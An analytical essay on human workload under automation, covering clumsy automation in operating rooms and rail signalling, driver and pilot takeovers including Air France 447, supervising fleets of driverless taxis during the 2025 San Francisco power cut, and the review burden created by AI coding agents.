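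Both the doctors and the controllers are busiest when the patient is taken off the heart-lung machine and the heart has to work by itself again. Precise, automatic control of the drugs should help most at this point, but this was also when the controllers gave the most alarms and were hardest to sort out. The same problem could produce several different messages, and after a series of alarms it was very hard to tell whether any drug had flowed between them.

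The doctors knew that a mistake in setting up a controller could cause trouble later and tried to guard against it, mostly without success. In several incidents, a controller delivered drugs while the doctors thought it was off, and they saw the patient's condition change without realizing why. They treated the changes correctly in every case, and no patient was harmed. The incidents involved wrongly assembled equipment, device problems and a confusing display, so they are not pure examples of automation working as designed. Only the alarms and messages fit the pattern, because the designers intended the controller to produce them.

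Both operating-room studies were observational. They show clearly what the extra work was and when it came, but they can't show whether total workload was higher than with the old equipment, even at the peak. Testing that would require the same people to do the same busy task with different amounts of automation.

### Automation that still helps in a disruption

*Impact of automation* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2014) reports such a comparison in rail signalling, and its results are the best reason to doubt that automation must add work when things go wrong. Signallers choose each train's route through an area and the order in which trains pass through junctions. A separate system, the interlocking, prevents them from setting conflicting routes.

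Six signallers from a large signal box in London, each with at least five years' experience there, worked in a simulator of an area they knew. They did the same 30-minute scenario at three levels of automation, in different orders:

- **Low:** the signaller set every route by hand on the screen.
- **Medium:** the signaller could switch on fixed routes, and any train that arrived at the start of one followed it automatically. A train that had to go another way needed a route set by hand.
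- **High:** a system called Automatic Route Setting read the timetable, set the routes and decided which train should go first when two were in conflict.

After 15 minutes, an experimenter announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signallers had to send trains around it. They rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes. The average ratings were:

| Level of automation | Before the closure | After the closure |
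|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.40 | 5.52 |
| Medium | 3.31 | 4.37 |
| High | 1.77 | 3.69 |

Workload rose at every level of automation, by almost two points at the highest level and a little over one point at the others. Balfe and colleagues think that signallers using high automation suddenly had to get involved in routing and work out what was going on, whereas those setting routes by hand were already involved. They suggest that the highest level might therefore count as clumsy automation.

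By Wiener's definition, however, it wasn't, because the signallers still had less work with high automation than without it, even after the closure. The difference shrank from 2.6 points to 1.8. A steep rise in workload may itself be a problem, because people have to adjust quickly, but it doesn't mean the peak is higher than it would have been by hand.

The time signallers spent on manual tasks helps explain the result. Averaged over the two halves of the session, they spent 127 seconds setting routes at the low level of automation and 16 seconds at the high level. But they spent about 14 seconds placing reminders at the high level, compared with about 2 seconds at the low level. Reminders are markers that block a signal or a section of track. They are meant as a safety device, but signallers also use them to stop the automation from sending trains where they don't want them. For these two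 activities, $R$ was therefore about 111 seconds and $A$ about 12. These figures don't include the mental work of deciding what to block and guessing what the automation would do next, which the workload ratings should at least partly reflect.

Average performance didn't get worse with more automation either. The simulator scored each session against the timetable, and the average was 85% with high automation, 82% with medium and 75% with low. Scores also varied least between signallers at the high level, but two of the six did better at the medium level. The simulator gave only one score for the whole session, so we don't know how well anyone did after the closure.

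Six people is a very small sample, although each worked at all three levels and the differences in workload were statistically significant. I worry more that the disruption was mild. The experimenters chose one that needed little communication, because phone calls would have added work at every level and could have hidden the effect of the automation. Many real disruptions involve a lot of communication and last longer than 15 minutes. Delays can then spread until few trains are running to the timetable that the automation relies on.

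Balfe and colleagues cite their own 2012 qualitative study of signallers, which was less favourable to automation. It found that automation did not reduce workload when trains were delayed or equipment failed, and that mental workload might have risen in general because signallers had to anticipate what the automation would do. This could be consistent with the more favourable result, since the automation may help a great deal when one platform closes and much less when half the timetable is disrupted. An experiment that increased the disruption in steps could find the point at which the automation stops helping.

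### What makes the difference

The signalling system kept most of its value after the closure because most of its work was unaffected. It went on setting routes for trains elsewhere while the signaller dealt with one station. A change of runway, by contrast, affects the part of the route that the aircraft is about to fly. The flight computer can still hold a height or a heading, but its plan for the approach is useless until the crew replace it. Automation is more likely to help in a disruption that leaves a large part of its work unaffected.

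Workload also depends on how much the operator has to do to correct the machine. A signaller can keep the automation from acting at a location by placing a reminder, without specifying an alternative. An airliner's crew has to enter a complete new approach into the flight computer and then check it. Kirlik's model suggests why short instructions are valuable. In the model, when urgent work is waiting, the operator in the earlier example should engage an autopilot that takes one second to set up but ignore the same autopilot if it takes three.

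Operators can do some of the work before the busiest moments. At the medium level in the signalling experiment, workload was high for the first few minutes, while the signallers set up the fixed routes, and then fell. The anaesthetists also arranged their screens in advance, to leave less work for later. This helps only if the preparation is still useful when trouble comes. Signallers could keep most of their fixed routes after the platform closed, but a flight crew that has programmed one approach has to start again if the controller gives them another.

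Checking is the other part of $A$, and it depends on how clearly the machine shows what it is doing. A crew may need only a few seconds to enter a new runway but much longer to confirm that the computer has processed the entry as they intended. Setting a target on the infusion controller was easy, but it was hard to tell afterwards what the controller was doing. A faster keyboard or a simpler menu would have done little to help a doctor tell whether a drug had been flowing for the last minute.

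These explanations come from comparing studies of very different jobs, and no study varied one of these features while holding the others constant. But they suggest why designers can overlook the problem. Woods and colleagues point out that designers often build new technology around textbook situations, in which the extra work is smallest. For example, a demonstration flight on the planned route to the planned runway would show the work that automation saves but little of the work it adds.

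Woods and colleagues also argue that clumsiness lies in how people use a technology in a given situation, rather than in the technology itself. The runway example supports this claim. If the controller had changed the runway 20 minutes earlier, the crew could have done the same three minutes of reprogramming and checking during cruise. The approach would then have required only the 1.5 minutes of flying tasks, a ratio of 0.30 instead of 0.90, with the same computer and crew.

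## Why taking over after a quiet period is demanding

A flight computer can still hold an altitude or heading while the crew reprogram it during an approach. When the automation itself fails, operators lose that help too and must take back all the work the machine had been doing, $R$. Some of the added work, $A$, also remains, because they have to find out what the machine was doing and which parts of it still function. Often this happens after a long period with almost nothing to do.

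### The steps and the time they take

A takeover has five steps:

1. The operator notices that the automation has failed. An alarm can make this immediate, but a silent failure may take much longer to discover.
2. They rebuild a picture of the situation, such as where the car or aircraft is heading and what is near it.
3. They decide what to do.
4. They act, which may first mean putting something down and getting their hands back to the controls.
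5. They stabilise the process, correcting their first inputs until it does what they want.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same sequence for drivers, up to the first press of the brake or turn of the wheel. The steps can overlap or happen in a different order, so a driver may brake before looking around.

All five have to fit into the time between the warning and the moment when it is too late:

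$$T_{\text{spare}} = T_{\text{warning}} - (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{rebuild}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{stabilise}})$$

Suppose that a car warns its driver seven seconds before its lane ends, and that the steps of taking over take 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1.5 seconds, or 6.5 seconds in total. The driver has half a second to spare. If he first spends two seconds finishing a text message, he is 1.5 seconds short and has to skip a step or do it badly. Finishing the message raises his workload ratio from 0.93 to 1.21.

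The end of a lane sets a single deadline. In an aircraft or a control room, new work keeps arriving after the failure, so a short delay can take a long time to make up. Suppose that manual control takes 0.8 seconds of work per second, and that the operator loses the first five seconds. Four seconds of work have piled up. The operator can clear only 0.2 seconds of this backlog each second, so catching up takes another 20 seconds.

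With a delay of $d$ seconds and $p$ seconds of new work per second, the time needed to catch up is

$$\frac{pd}{1-p}$$

If $p$ is 0.95 instead of 0.8, the same five-second delay takes 95 seconds to make up, and if $p$ is 1 or more, the operator never catches up. Even this is optimistic, because work can grow while it is delayed. For example, an aircraft that has started to climb too steeply loses speed while the pilot is busy elsewhere, and then needs a larger correction.

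### Missing information and missing practice

An operator who has stopped following the process has lost situation awareness and must recover it before the second step is complete. Researchers call such an operator "out of the loop". *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. Whether awareness keeps falling as the degree of automation rises is a separate question.

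Driving experiments support this explanation less directly than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had been looking at something else, with their hands free, took over only 0.29 seconds later on average than drivers with no other task, which seems too little time to rebuild a picture of the traffic. But the measurement stops at the driver's first action, which may come before the driver understands what is happening, so a small delay doesn't rule out a large gap in awareness.

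The later steps need skill as well as information. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on what automation leaves for people to do, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge distinguished the manual control skills needed to take over and stabilise a process from the cognitive skills needed to find the fault. *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), Human Factors 101's summary of her argument, raises the concern that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a person who takes over acts less precisely than before.

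Working long-haul pilots may get little practice despite flying hundreds of hours. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, covers Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic after its autopilot disconnected. In the six months before the accident, its three pilots had flown 346, 204 and 368 hours but had made only 18, 9 and 16 landings. According to an internal Air France review cited by BEA, some long-haul pilots had poor piloting abilities.

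The copilots may never have learned to fly by hand at high altitude. Neither had received any in-flight training in it, and in normal service an autopilot does that flying. These figures therefore do not show that the pilots had lost a skill. Bainbridge's argument covers skills that fade, but automation can also keep people from learning a skill.

### The cases that are left over

Bainbridge also objected that designers automate what they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought about how to support them. Human Factors 101 quotes her point that taking away the easy parts of the work can make the difficult parts more difficult.

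This sentence is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that the operator now meets only difficult cases. Suppose an operator handles all of a plant's 1,000 disturbances a year by hand, and 50 of them, or one in twenty, are hard. If automation then handles the 950 easy disturbances and 30 of the hard ones, the 20 left for the operator are all hard. The average difficulty of the operator's cases has risen sharply, but no disturbance has become harder, and the operator has 30 fewer hard ones to get wrong.

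Bainbridge claims that the 20 remaining disturbances become harder than they would have been under manual control. This is plausible, because handling the 950 easy ones gave the operator practice and showed how the plant was behaving that day. To test the claim, researchers would have to give the same hard case to people who had just handled easy ones and to people who had watched a machine handle them. Counting how often operators fail after the automation fails doesn't test it, because the rate could be high simply because the automation leaves them the hard cases.

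### Tired without having been busy

An operator with little to do may not be rested. In *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation*, Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995) had people in a laboratory do a tracking task, which requires continuous manual corrections, while managing resources and monitoring several displays. In some periods the computer did the tracking.

With automatic tracking, people reported a lower workload, managed resources better and monitored more accurately, though more slowly. But their fatigue increased as much as it did with manual tracking.

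Fatigue rose equally under automation and manual control, which counts against the idea that automation saves an operator's energy for an emergency. It also means that fatigue alone can't explain why someone would perform worse after automation than after manual control. The people in this experiment still had two other jobs to do, however. A person who only supervises has much less to do, and the drowsy drivers in Cha's ten-minute sessions suggest that this may be worse.

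An operator supervising automation can also save effort by paying less attention. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Automation and mental workload*, written by the accident investigator Mark Young, points out that operators who do this are likely to perform worse when they have to take over. When a failure occurs, an operator may therefore be tired from monitoring or unprepared because they weren't paying enough attention.

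### Does attention itself shrink?

The explanations so far involve a lack of information, practice or rest, and assume that the operator's mental capacity stays the same. Traditional models of attention also treat capacity as fixed, and the operator is overloaded when a task demands more than that. In *Malleable attentional resources theory*, Young and Stanton (2002) proposed that capacity shrinks when a task demands very little. A failure that the operator could normally handle would then demand more attention than the operator has available.

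The theory offers an explanation for why underload harms performance. Young and Stanton noted in *Attention and automation* that researchers widely accepted this effect but had rarely tried to explain it.

Shrinkage would make a backlog much harder to clear. In the example above, the operator lost five seconds and needed 20 more to catch up. With 90% of normal capacity, the operator could reduce the backlog by only 0.1 seconds each second, and would need 40 seconds. With 80% or less, they would never catch up. If the task took only half of normal capacity, an operator with 80% could still keep up.

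Young and Stanton tested the theory in a driving simulator with four levels of vehicle automation. They measured workload with a side task and recorded where the drivers looked. Young (2024) explains in *Staying in Control*, an article for aviation professionals, that experimenters can use these recordings to detect a change in capacity by comparing the number of answers a driver gives on the side task with the time the driver spends on it.

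Suppose a driver looks at the side task for 20 seconds during manual driving and gives 10 answers, then looks at it for 60 seconds in the automated car and gives 24. The higher total suggests that driving now takes up less attention. But the driver gives only 0.4 answers per second of looking, down from 0.5, which Young would interpret as a loss of capacity.

Those numbers could have at least two other explanations. A driver with a whole minute for the side task has less reason to hurry. People can also keep thinking about a problem after looking away from it. In Young's example, the side task is to rotate figures mentally and decide whether they match. A manual driver might glance at the figures, work out the answer while looking at the road, and then press the button. The experimenter would count the answer but not all of the thinking time, which would make the manual driver look more efficient.

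A better test would separate shrunken capacity from inattention. An inattentive operator has normal capacity but directs it at the wrong thing, so once an alarm has brought their attention back, they should work at normal speed, apart from catching up on what they missed. An operator whose capacity has shrunk should stay slow for a while, even when looking at the right display and trying hard.

Researchers could put one group through a quiet period and keep another moderately busy, then sound an unmistakable alarm and give both groups a new, demanding problem. The problem should not depend on anything that happened before the alarm, so that neither group has missed information it needs. If the quiet group still did worse, inattention alone could not explain it. The researchers would also have to check for drowsiness. If reduced capacity is the cause, the difference should disappear on a problem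 easy enough to fit within that capacity.

The later work that Young describes adds detail to the theory but doesn't make this separation. His analysis suggests that capacity falls within about the first minute of low demand. Recovery may also take up to a minute, whereas the designers of automated cars aim for 10 to 15 seconds. In one of his simulator studies, the automation failed to respond when the car in front slowed. Skilled drivers coped better than less experienced ones, which Young attributes to a habit of braking without conscious thought.

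In that study, however, the drivers had to discover the failure themselves. Someone who brakes late may have less capacity or may not have been watching the car in front, and skilled drivers may be better at both watching and braking. Young says recovery is still under investigation. The theory remains a reasonable explanation of why people struggle after a quiet period, but inattention can explain much of the same evidence without assuming that capacity changes.

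### How quickly drivers take over

Takeovers have been easiest to time in cars. Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times. Takeover time ran from a warning, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

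The slowest times don't mean that drivers were incapable of acting sooner. Politis and colleagues (2018) gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they took over after 19.8 seconds on average. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) also found that drivers took longer when they had longer:

| Time available | Average takeover time | Share of the time used |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 38% |
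| 4 s | 2.05 s | 51% |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 45% |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 43% |

Drivers seem to respond faster when the situation is more urgent, so an average takeover time reflects both how quickly they can take over and how quickly they think they need to. Zhang and colleagues call for research that distinguishes ability from motivation.

They also compared conditions within the same studies, which gives better evidence about causes than comparing different studies. The table shows how much each condition changed the average takeover time. Results marked with an asterisk come from five or fewer studies.

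| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver able to anticipate the warning* | −0.54 s |
| A warning instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
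| Sound instead of a visual warning only* | −1.41 s |

Holding a device delayed drivers much more than looking at something did. Part of the delay probably came from having to put the device down, and part may have come from reluctance to stop using it. Drivers were also much faster if they had taken over once before, and they may have learned what to do or just expected another failure. A driver on a real road may go months without a takeover, so times from a first attempt are probably a better guide than an average that includes repeats.

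A smaller meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covers 51 studies and partly disagrees with Zhang and colleagues. It associates higher traffic volumes with faster takeovers, by about 11% per increment, whereas their few direct comparisons show slower ones. Both could be true, because traffic gives a driver more to take in but can also make the driver more watchful or the situation more urgent. Both reviews associate warnings with faster takeovers, but the smaller one reports a 65% reduction in takeover time, while Zhang and colleagues' reduction of 0.58 seconds is only about a fifth of their overall average.

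Drivers may need more than three seconds' notice even though the average takeover time is 2.72 seconds, because that time ends at the driver's first action, before the car is stable. Radlmayr and Bengler (2015) concluded from eleven studies that less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues (2017) considered ten seconds adequate. Some drivers also take longer than the average, and times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the standard deviation. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that collisions come from the extremes of the distribution.

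### Speed and quality are not workload

Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis measured how soon drivers acted but not how well they took over, as Martens and Zhang point out. Other research examines the quality of the takeover, such as whether drivers brake too hard, leave their lane or crash. Neither kind of result shows how much workload the driver had.

A slow response is as ambiguous here as it was for Cha's drivers, and it may also mean that the driver is calmly using the time available. Radlmayr and Bengler associated longer time budgets with slower but better takeovers. A fast response is no easier to interpret, because drivers with three seconds acted sooner than drivers with seven but were under more time pressure.

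Workload is difficult to measure during a takeover. A single rating of the whole drive would obscure the workload of the takeover, a side task would compete with the emergency for the driver's attention, and a sudden alarm can change pupil size and heart rate by startling the driver. Researchers could combine these measures and compare each driver with someone who meets the same hazard while already driving by hand. Without that comparison, high workload during a takeover could be due to the hazard rather than the takeover.

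### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Flight 447 was cruising at about 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. BEA reconstructed what happened next:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. One copilot says that he has the controls. |
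| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:51 | A stall warning sounds and continues for 54 seconds. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without consistent airspeed readings, the automation stopped flying the aircraft and the flight controls switched to a mode without the normal protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

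The copilots suddenly had several jobs. One had to hold the aircraft steady by hand in turbulence, with controls that responded unusually to sideways inputs. The aircraft had rolled more than eight degrees within two seconds. The other copilot had to find out what was wrong, but none of the messages on the screen identified the airspeed problem. They also had to recognize that the procedure for unreliable airspeed applied, but neither called for it. A different alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

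This crew would have scored very well in an experiment on takeover times, because the pilot took the controls almost as soon as an alarm announced the disconnection. But he pulled the nose up sharply before either crew member had worked out what was happening. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute while losing speed, and less than a minute after the disconnection it had left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely.

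The initial situation did not require such large inputs. Even in the new control mode, the aircraft would practically hold its level by itself, and the pilot needed only moderate corrections to keep the wings level. His first response created much of the later work. BEA describes how the crew's failure to understand the situation and the breakdown of their cooperation made each other worse. The second copilot, trying to help, changed the source of his colleague's speed display just as the original source was about to recover, which prolonged the false reading.

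The BEA's analysis gives some support to a workload explanation. The BEA wrote that the pilot flying may have been "overloaded" by handling the aircraft while trying to understand the failure. It lists saturation of his mental resources as one of several possible reasons he kept the nose up. High workload and cockpit noise may also explain why neither copilot mentioned the stall warning.

But overload does not appear by name in the final list of contributing factors. The list includes the crew's failure to understand what was happening, their poor management of the startle effect, missing training and the lack of a clear display of the airspeed problem. All of these can increase workload, but they would also have caused trouble for a crew with time to spare. Crews in earlier airspeed failures hadn't applied the emergency procedure either, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it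 irrelevant. But those earlier crews generally stayed close to their flight path, so they didn't have to recover from a stall.

The accident is also weak evidence that a quiet period reduces attention. The BEA does say that concentration is lower in cruise, which made the disconnection more surprising. But in the minutes before the disconnection, the copilots were busy avoiding turbulence and thinking about a climb, even though they had little to do by hand.

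When the captain returned, he did not identify the stall either. This is hard to explain by the workload of flying, since he had no controls to operate. He had missed the first minute and a half, and the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. The stall warning kept stopping and starting because the computer treated its measurements as invalid when the indicated speed fell too low. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back, as if the correct action had caused the stall.

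## When one person supervises many machines or AI agents

People who supervise many machines must make sense of problems they did not see begin every day, as the captain of Flight 447 had to when he came back to the cockpit. For example, a remote assistant for driverless taxis responds to a request for help from a car she wasn't watching, and then to one from another car somewhere else.

One person can supervise many machines because each needs so little attention. If a vehicle needs one minute of help an hour, a person who supervises only that vehicle has nothing to do for the other 59. Giving her more vehicles solves the underload, but her workload then depends on how many of them need help at the same time.

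### How many machines one person can handle

Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a formula that earlier researchers had proposed for robots on the ground:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

$NT$ is the neglect time, or how long a robot can run without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. $IT$ is the interaction time, or how long a person needs to restore its performance. If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 10. The operator spends a minute on each robot in turn and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

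This works only if the robots take turns perfectly. In practice, two may need help at once, so that one has to wait, or the operator may not notice that a robot needs her. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the waiting time, $WT$:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

With two minutes of waiting per interaction, the fan-out in the example drops from 10 to 4. They regard even this as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles one person could control.

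In a test of the idea, 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the operators changed the plan when something unexpected happened. Each person did one session with 7 such changes and one with 13. Each group of three had a different kind of support, ranging from a table of text to software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

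Drones spent 63% of their waiting time in the easier session, and 72% in the harder one, waiting for operators who hadn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell counted this kind of waiting whenever a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, so these figures may include some time operators spent thinking. When they took waiting into account, the predicted fan-out fell by 36% with the most automated support and by up to 67% with the other kinds.

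One kind of support seems to have backfired. The software highlighted future periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested ways to spread out the work. Operators kept trying to perfect the schedule and overlooked drones that already needed attention. In the harder session, their drones spent longer in queues than the drones of the group with the veto system. With three people per group, this is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a tool for avoiding busy periods can add work to them.

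### What happens when they all need help at once

Fan-out is based on averages, which are a good guide as long as the machines need help at unrelated times. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state this assumption in a related model, in which robots perform independent tasks.

Suppose a company has 300 driverless vehicles, and each needs one minute of an operator's help every hour. Ten operators have 600 minutes available per hour and 300 minutes of work, so they are busy 50% of the time. This looks comfortable, since in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite, performance got significantly worse when operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

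Random variation poses little threat to this company. If requests are independent, their hourly number has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{300}$, or 17, so an hour with more than 350 would be rare. But a storm or a power cut affects many vehicles at once, and the resulting surge in requests grows with the size of the fleet.

Suppose such an event raises requests to four an hour per vehicle. In an hour, 1,200 requests arrive, but the operators can answer only 600. After 30 minutes, 300 are waiting, and a new one will wait half an hour.

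The company then improves its software, which halves the routine requests, and it halves the staff to match. The remaining five operators are still 50% busy, so nothing seems to have changed, until the same event happens again:

| | 10 operators | 5 operators, better software |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests per hour | 300 | 150 |
| Requests they can answer per hour | 600 | 300 |
| Routine load | 50% | 50% |
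| Requests per hour during the event | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Left unanswered per hour | 600 | 900 |
| Waiting after 30 minutes | 300 | 450 |
| Time to clear the queue if the event then ends | 1 hour | 3 hours |

By staffing for the quiet load, the company saves money every day but moves the cost into the emergency.

The table assumes that vehicles keep sending requests while earlier ones are waiting. If each vehicle instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue is shorter, but only because stopped vehicles send no new requests. The queue levels off when the vehicles still moving send only as many requests as the operators can handle. With ten operators, 150 vehicles are moving and half the fleet is stuck. With five, only 75 are moving.

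The example also depends on the better software making no difference during the event. If it halved those requests too, 600 would arrive per hour and 300 would go unanswered, which is better than before the staff cuts. The company can therefore cut staff safely only if its improvements also work in the rare events. Assuming this would be risky, because engineers see far more routine requests than unusual ones and so have more chances to fix the causes of the routine ones.

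### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment. The confirmations had worked in smaller power cuts.

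The assistants neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 vehicles. However, not every vehicle is on the road at once, and staffing may have been different on the night of the power cut.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's regulator that some traffic lights were out by noon, but its cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

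Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Ordinary traffic caused some of them, so the total doesn't measure how many cars were waiting for an assistant. The total counts stops, including repeated stops by the same car, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis". On the same day, the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections.

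The overload also created work for emergency workers who were already dealing with a blackout. City officials told a hearing in March 2026 that they had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. A summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, links the hotline delays to the same surge in requests. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had to move by hand, but the city's head of emergency management said that they had to move many.

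According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular cars first. This is hard to do if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. In the queue example, every request takes one minute however long the queue is, but in a traffic jam the interaction time may grow as well.

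Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, who wrote the drone study with Mitchell, said the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

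The evening fits the queue example well. After quiet hours, a backlog formed when a shared cause produced requests faster than the assistants could answer them. Waymo's account gives neither the number of requests nor the number of assistants on duty, so we can't calculate how far demand exceeded capacity. We also don't know what the evening was like for the assistants, because once all of them are occupied, further requests lengthen the queue without necessarily making anyone work harder.

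Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests for remote assistance. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and its director of product management said that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). A car waiting for confirmation was operating at roughly level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where nothing happens until a person replies. The change gives the car more authority to go ahead.

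This should help a great deal in the next power cut. But a flood or a phone network failure could still produce a surge of different questions, and the company would need spare staff or another rule to handle them. Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative couldn't tell the city how many people it had added to handle surges.

### Reviewing what AI agents write

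Software companies now have a similar problem. An AI coding agent can write and test software with little supervision, then submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague normally reads before merging it into the company's code. A developer can keep several agents busy, but someone still has to check their work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

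| | Before | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Output per developer therefore rose by a factor of 2.09, but not all of that was due to AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, they estimated an increase by a factor of 1.46. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave a smaller effect of adopting the tools, which was not statistically significant by conventional standards.

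He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. After accounting for developers being busier, they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a fix than with a new feature. These results show no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they leave out defects that nobody has found yet, and a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality once reviewers have become more lenient.

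The effect on reviewers is clearer. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. Yet the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without any comment roughly doubled.

He and colleagues counted reviews, not the time or effort that went into them, so the count doesn't show that reviewers' workload doubled. Someone who reviews twice as many changes half as carefully may be no busier than before. Reviewers may have coped by neglecting part of the checking, as some drivers of automated cars do. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without a comment, but it seems unlikely that people had time to read twice as many changes, and larger ones, as carefully as before.

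Changes that got a written human comment took longer. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny for these pull requests than core members did, although one might expect newcomers' work to need more checking.

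These three studies are about review in whole companies and projects, and they don't show how workload changes as one person supervises more agents. To find out, researchers could give the same developers one, two, four and eight agents on comparable tasks, plant some errors in the agents' code, and record how many the developers catch. They would need to measure workload both over the whole session and when several agents finish together. The experiment would also help show how far findings on older automation apply to generative AI.

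### How far the comparison with vehicles goes

The fan-out formula applies to coding agents in principle. If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and its result takes 5 minutes to check, one developer can supervise five agents. But she may first need 3 minutes to remember what she asked the agent to do and to work out how it did the task. That raises the interaction time to 8 minutes and lowers the fan-out to 3.5.

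Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation. They couldn't separate it from the rest of the interaction time, because mouse clicks don't show when someone has understood a problem. Operators go through a more severe form of it in a takeover, when they have to rebuild their picture of the situation. A developer who wrote the code herself would already have much of that picture.

Requests can also come in bursts. Agents that start similar tasks together may finish together, and a broken test server could stop all of them at once. If they share a faulty instruction, they may make the same mistake in every change. Correcting the instruction is then better than correcting each result, just as it was better for Waymo to send its cars information about the blackout than to answer each car's request.

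Unlike a vehicle blocking an ambulance, most pull requests can wait overnight. If 40 arrive on Monday afternoon and the team can review 20 a day, it can finish by Wednesday as long as few new ones come in. Some reviews are urgent, such as when an agent is changing a live system or repairing a security hole that attackers are already using.

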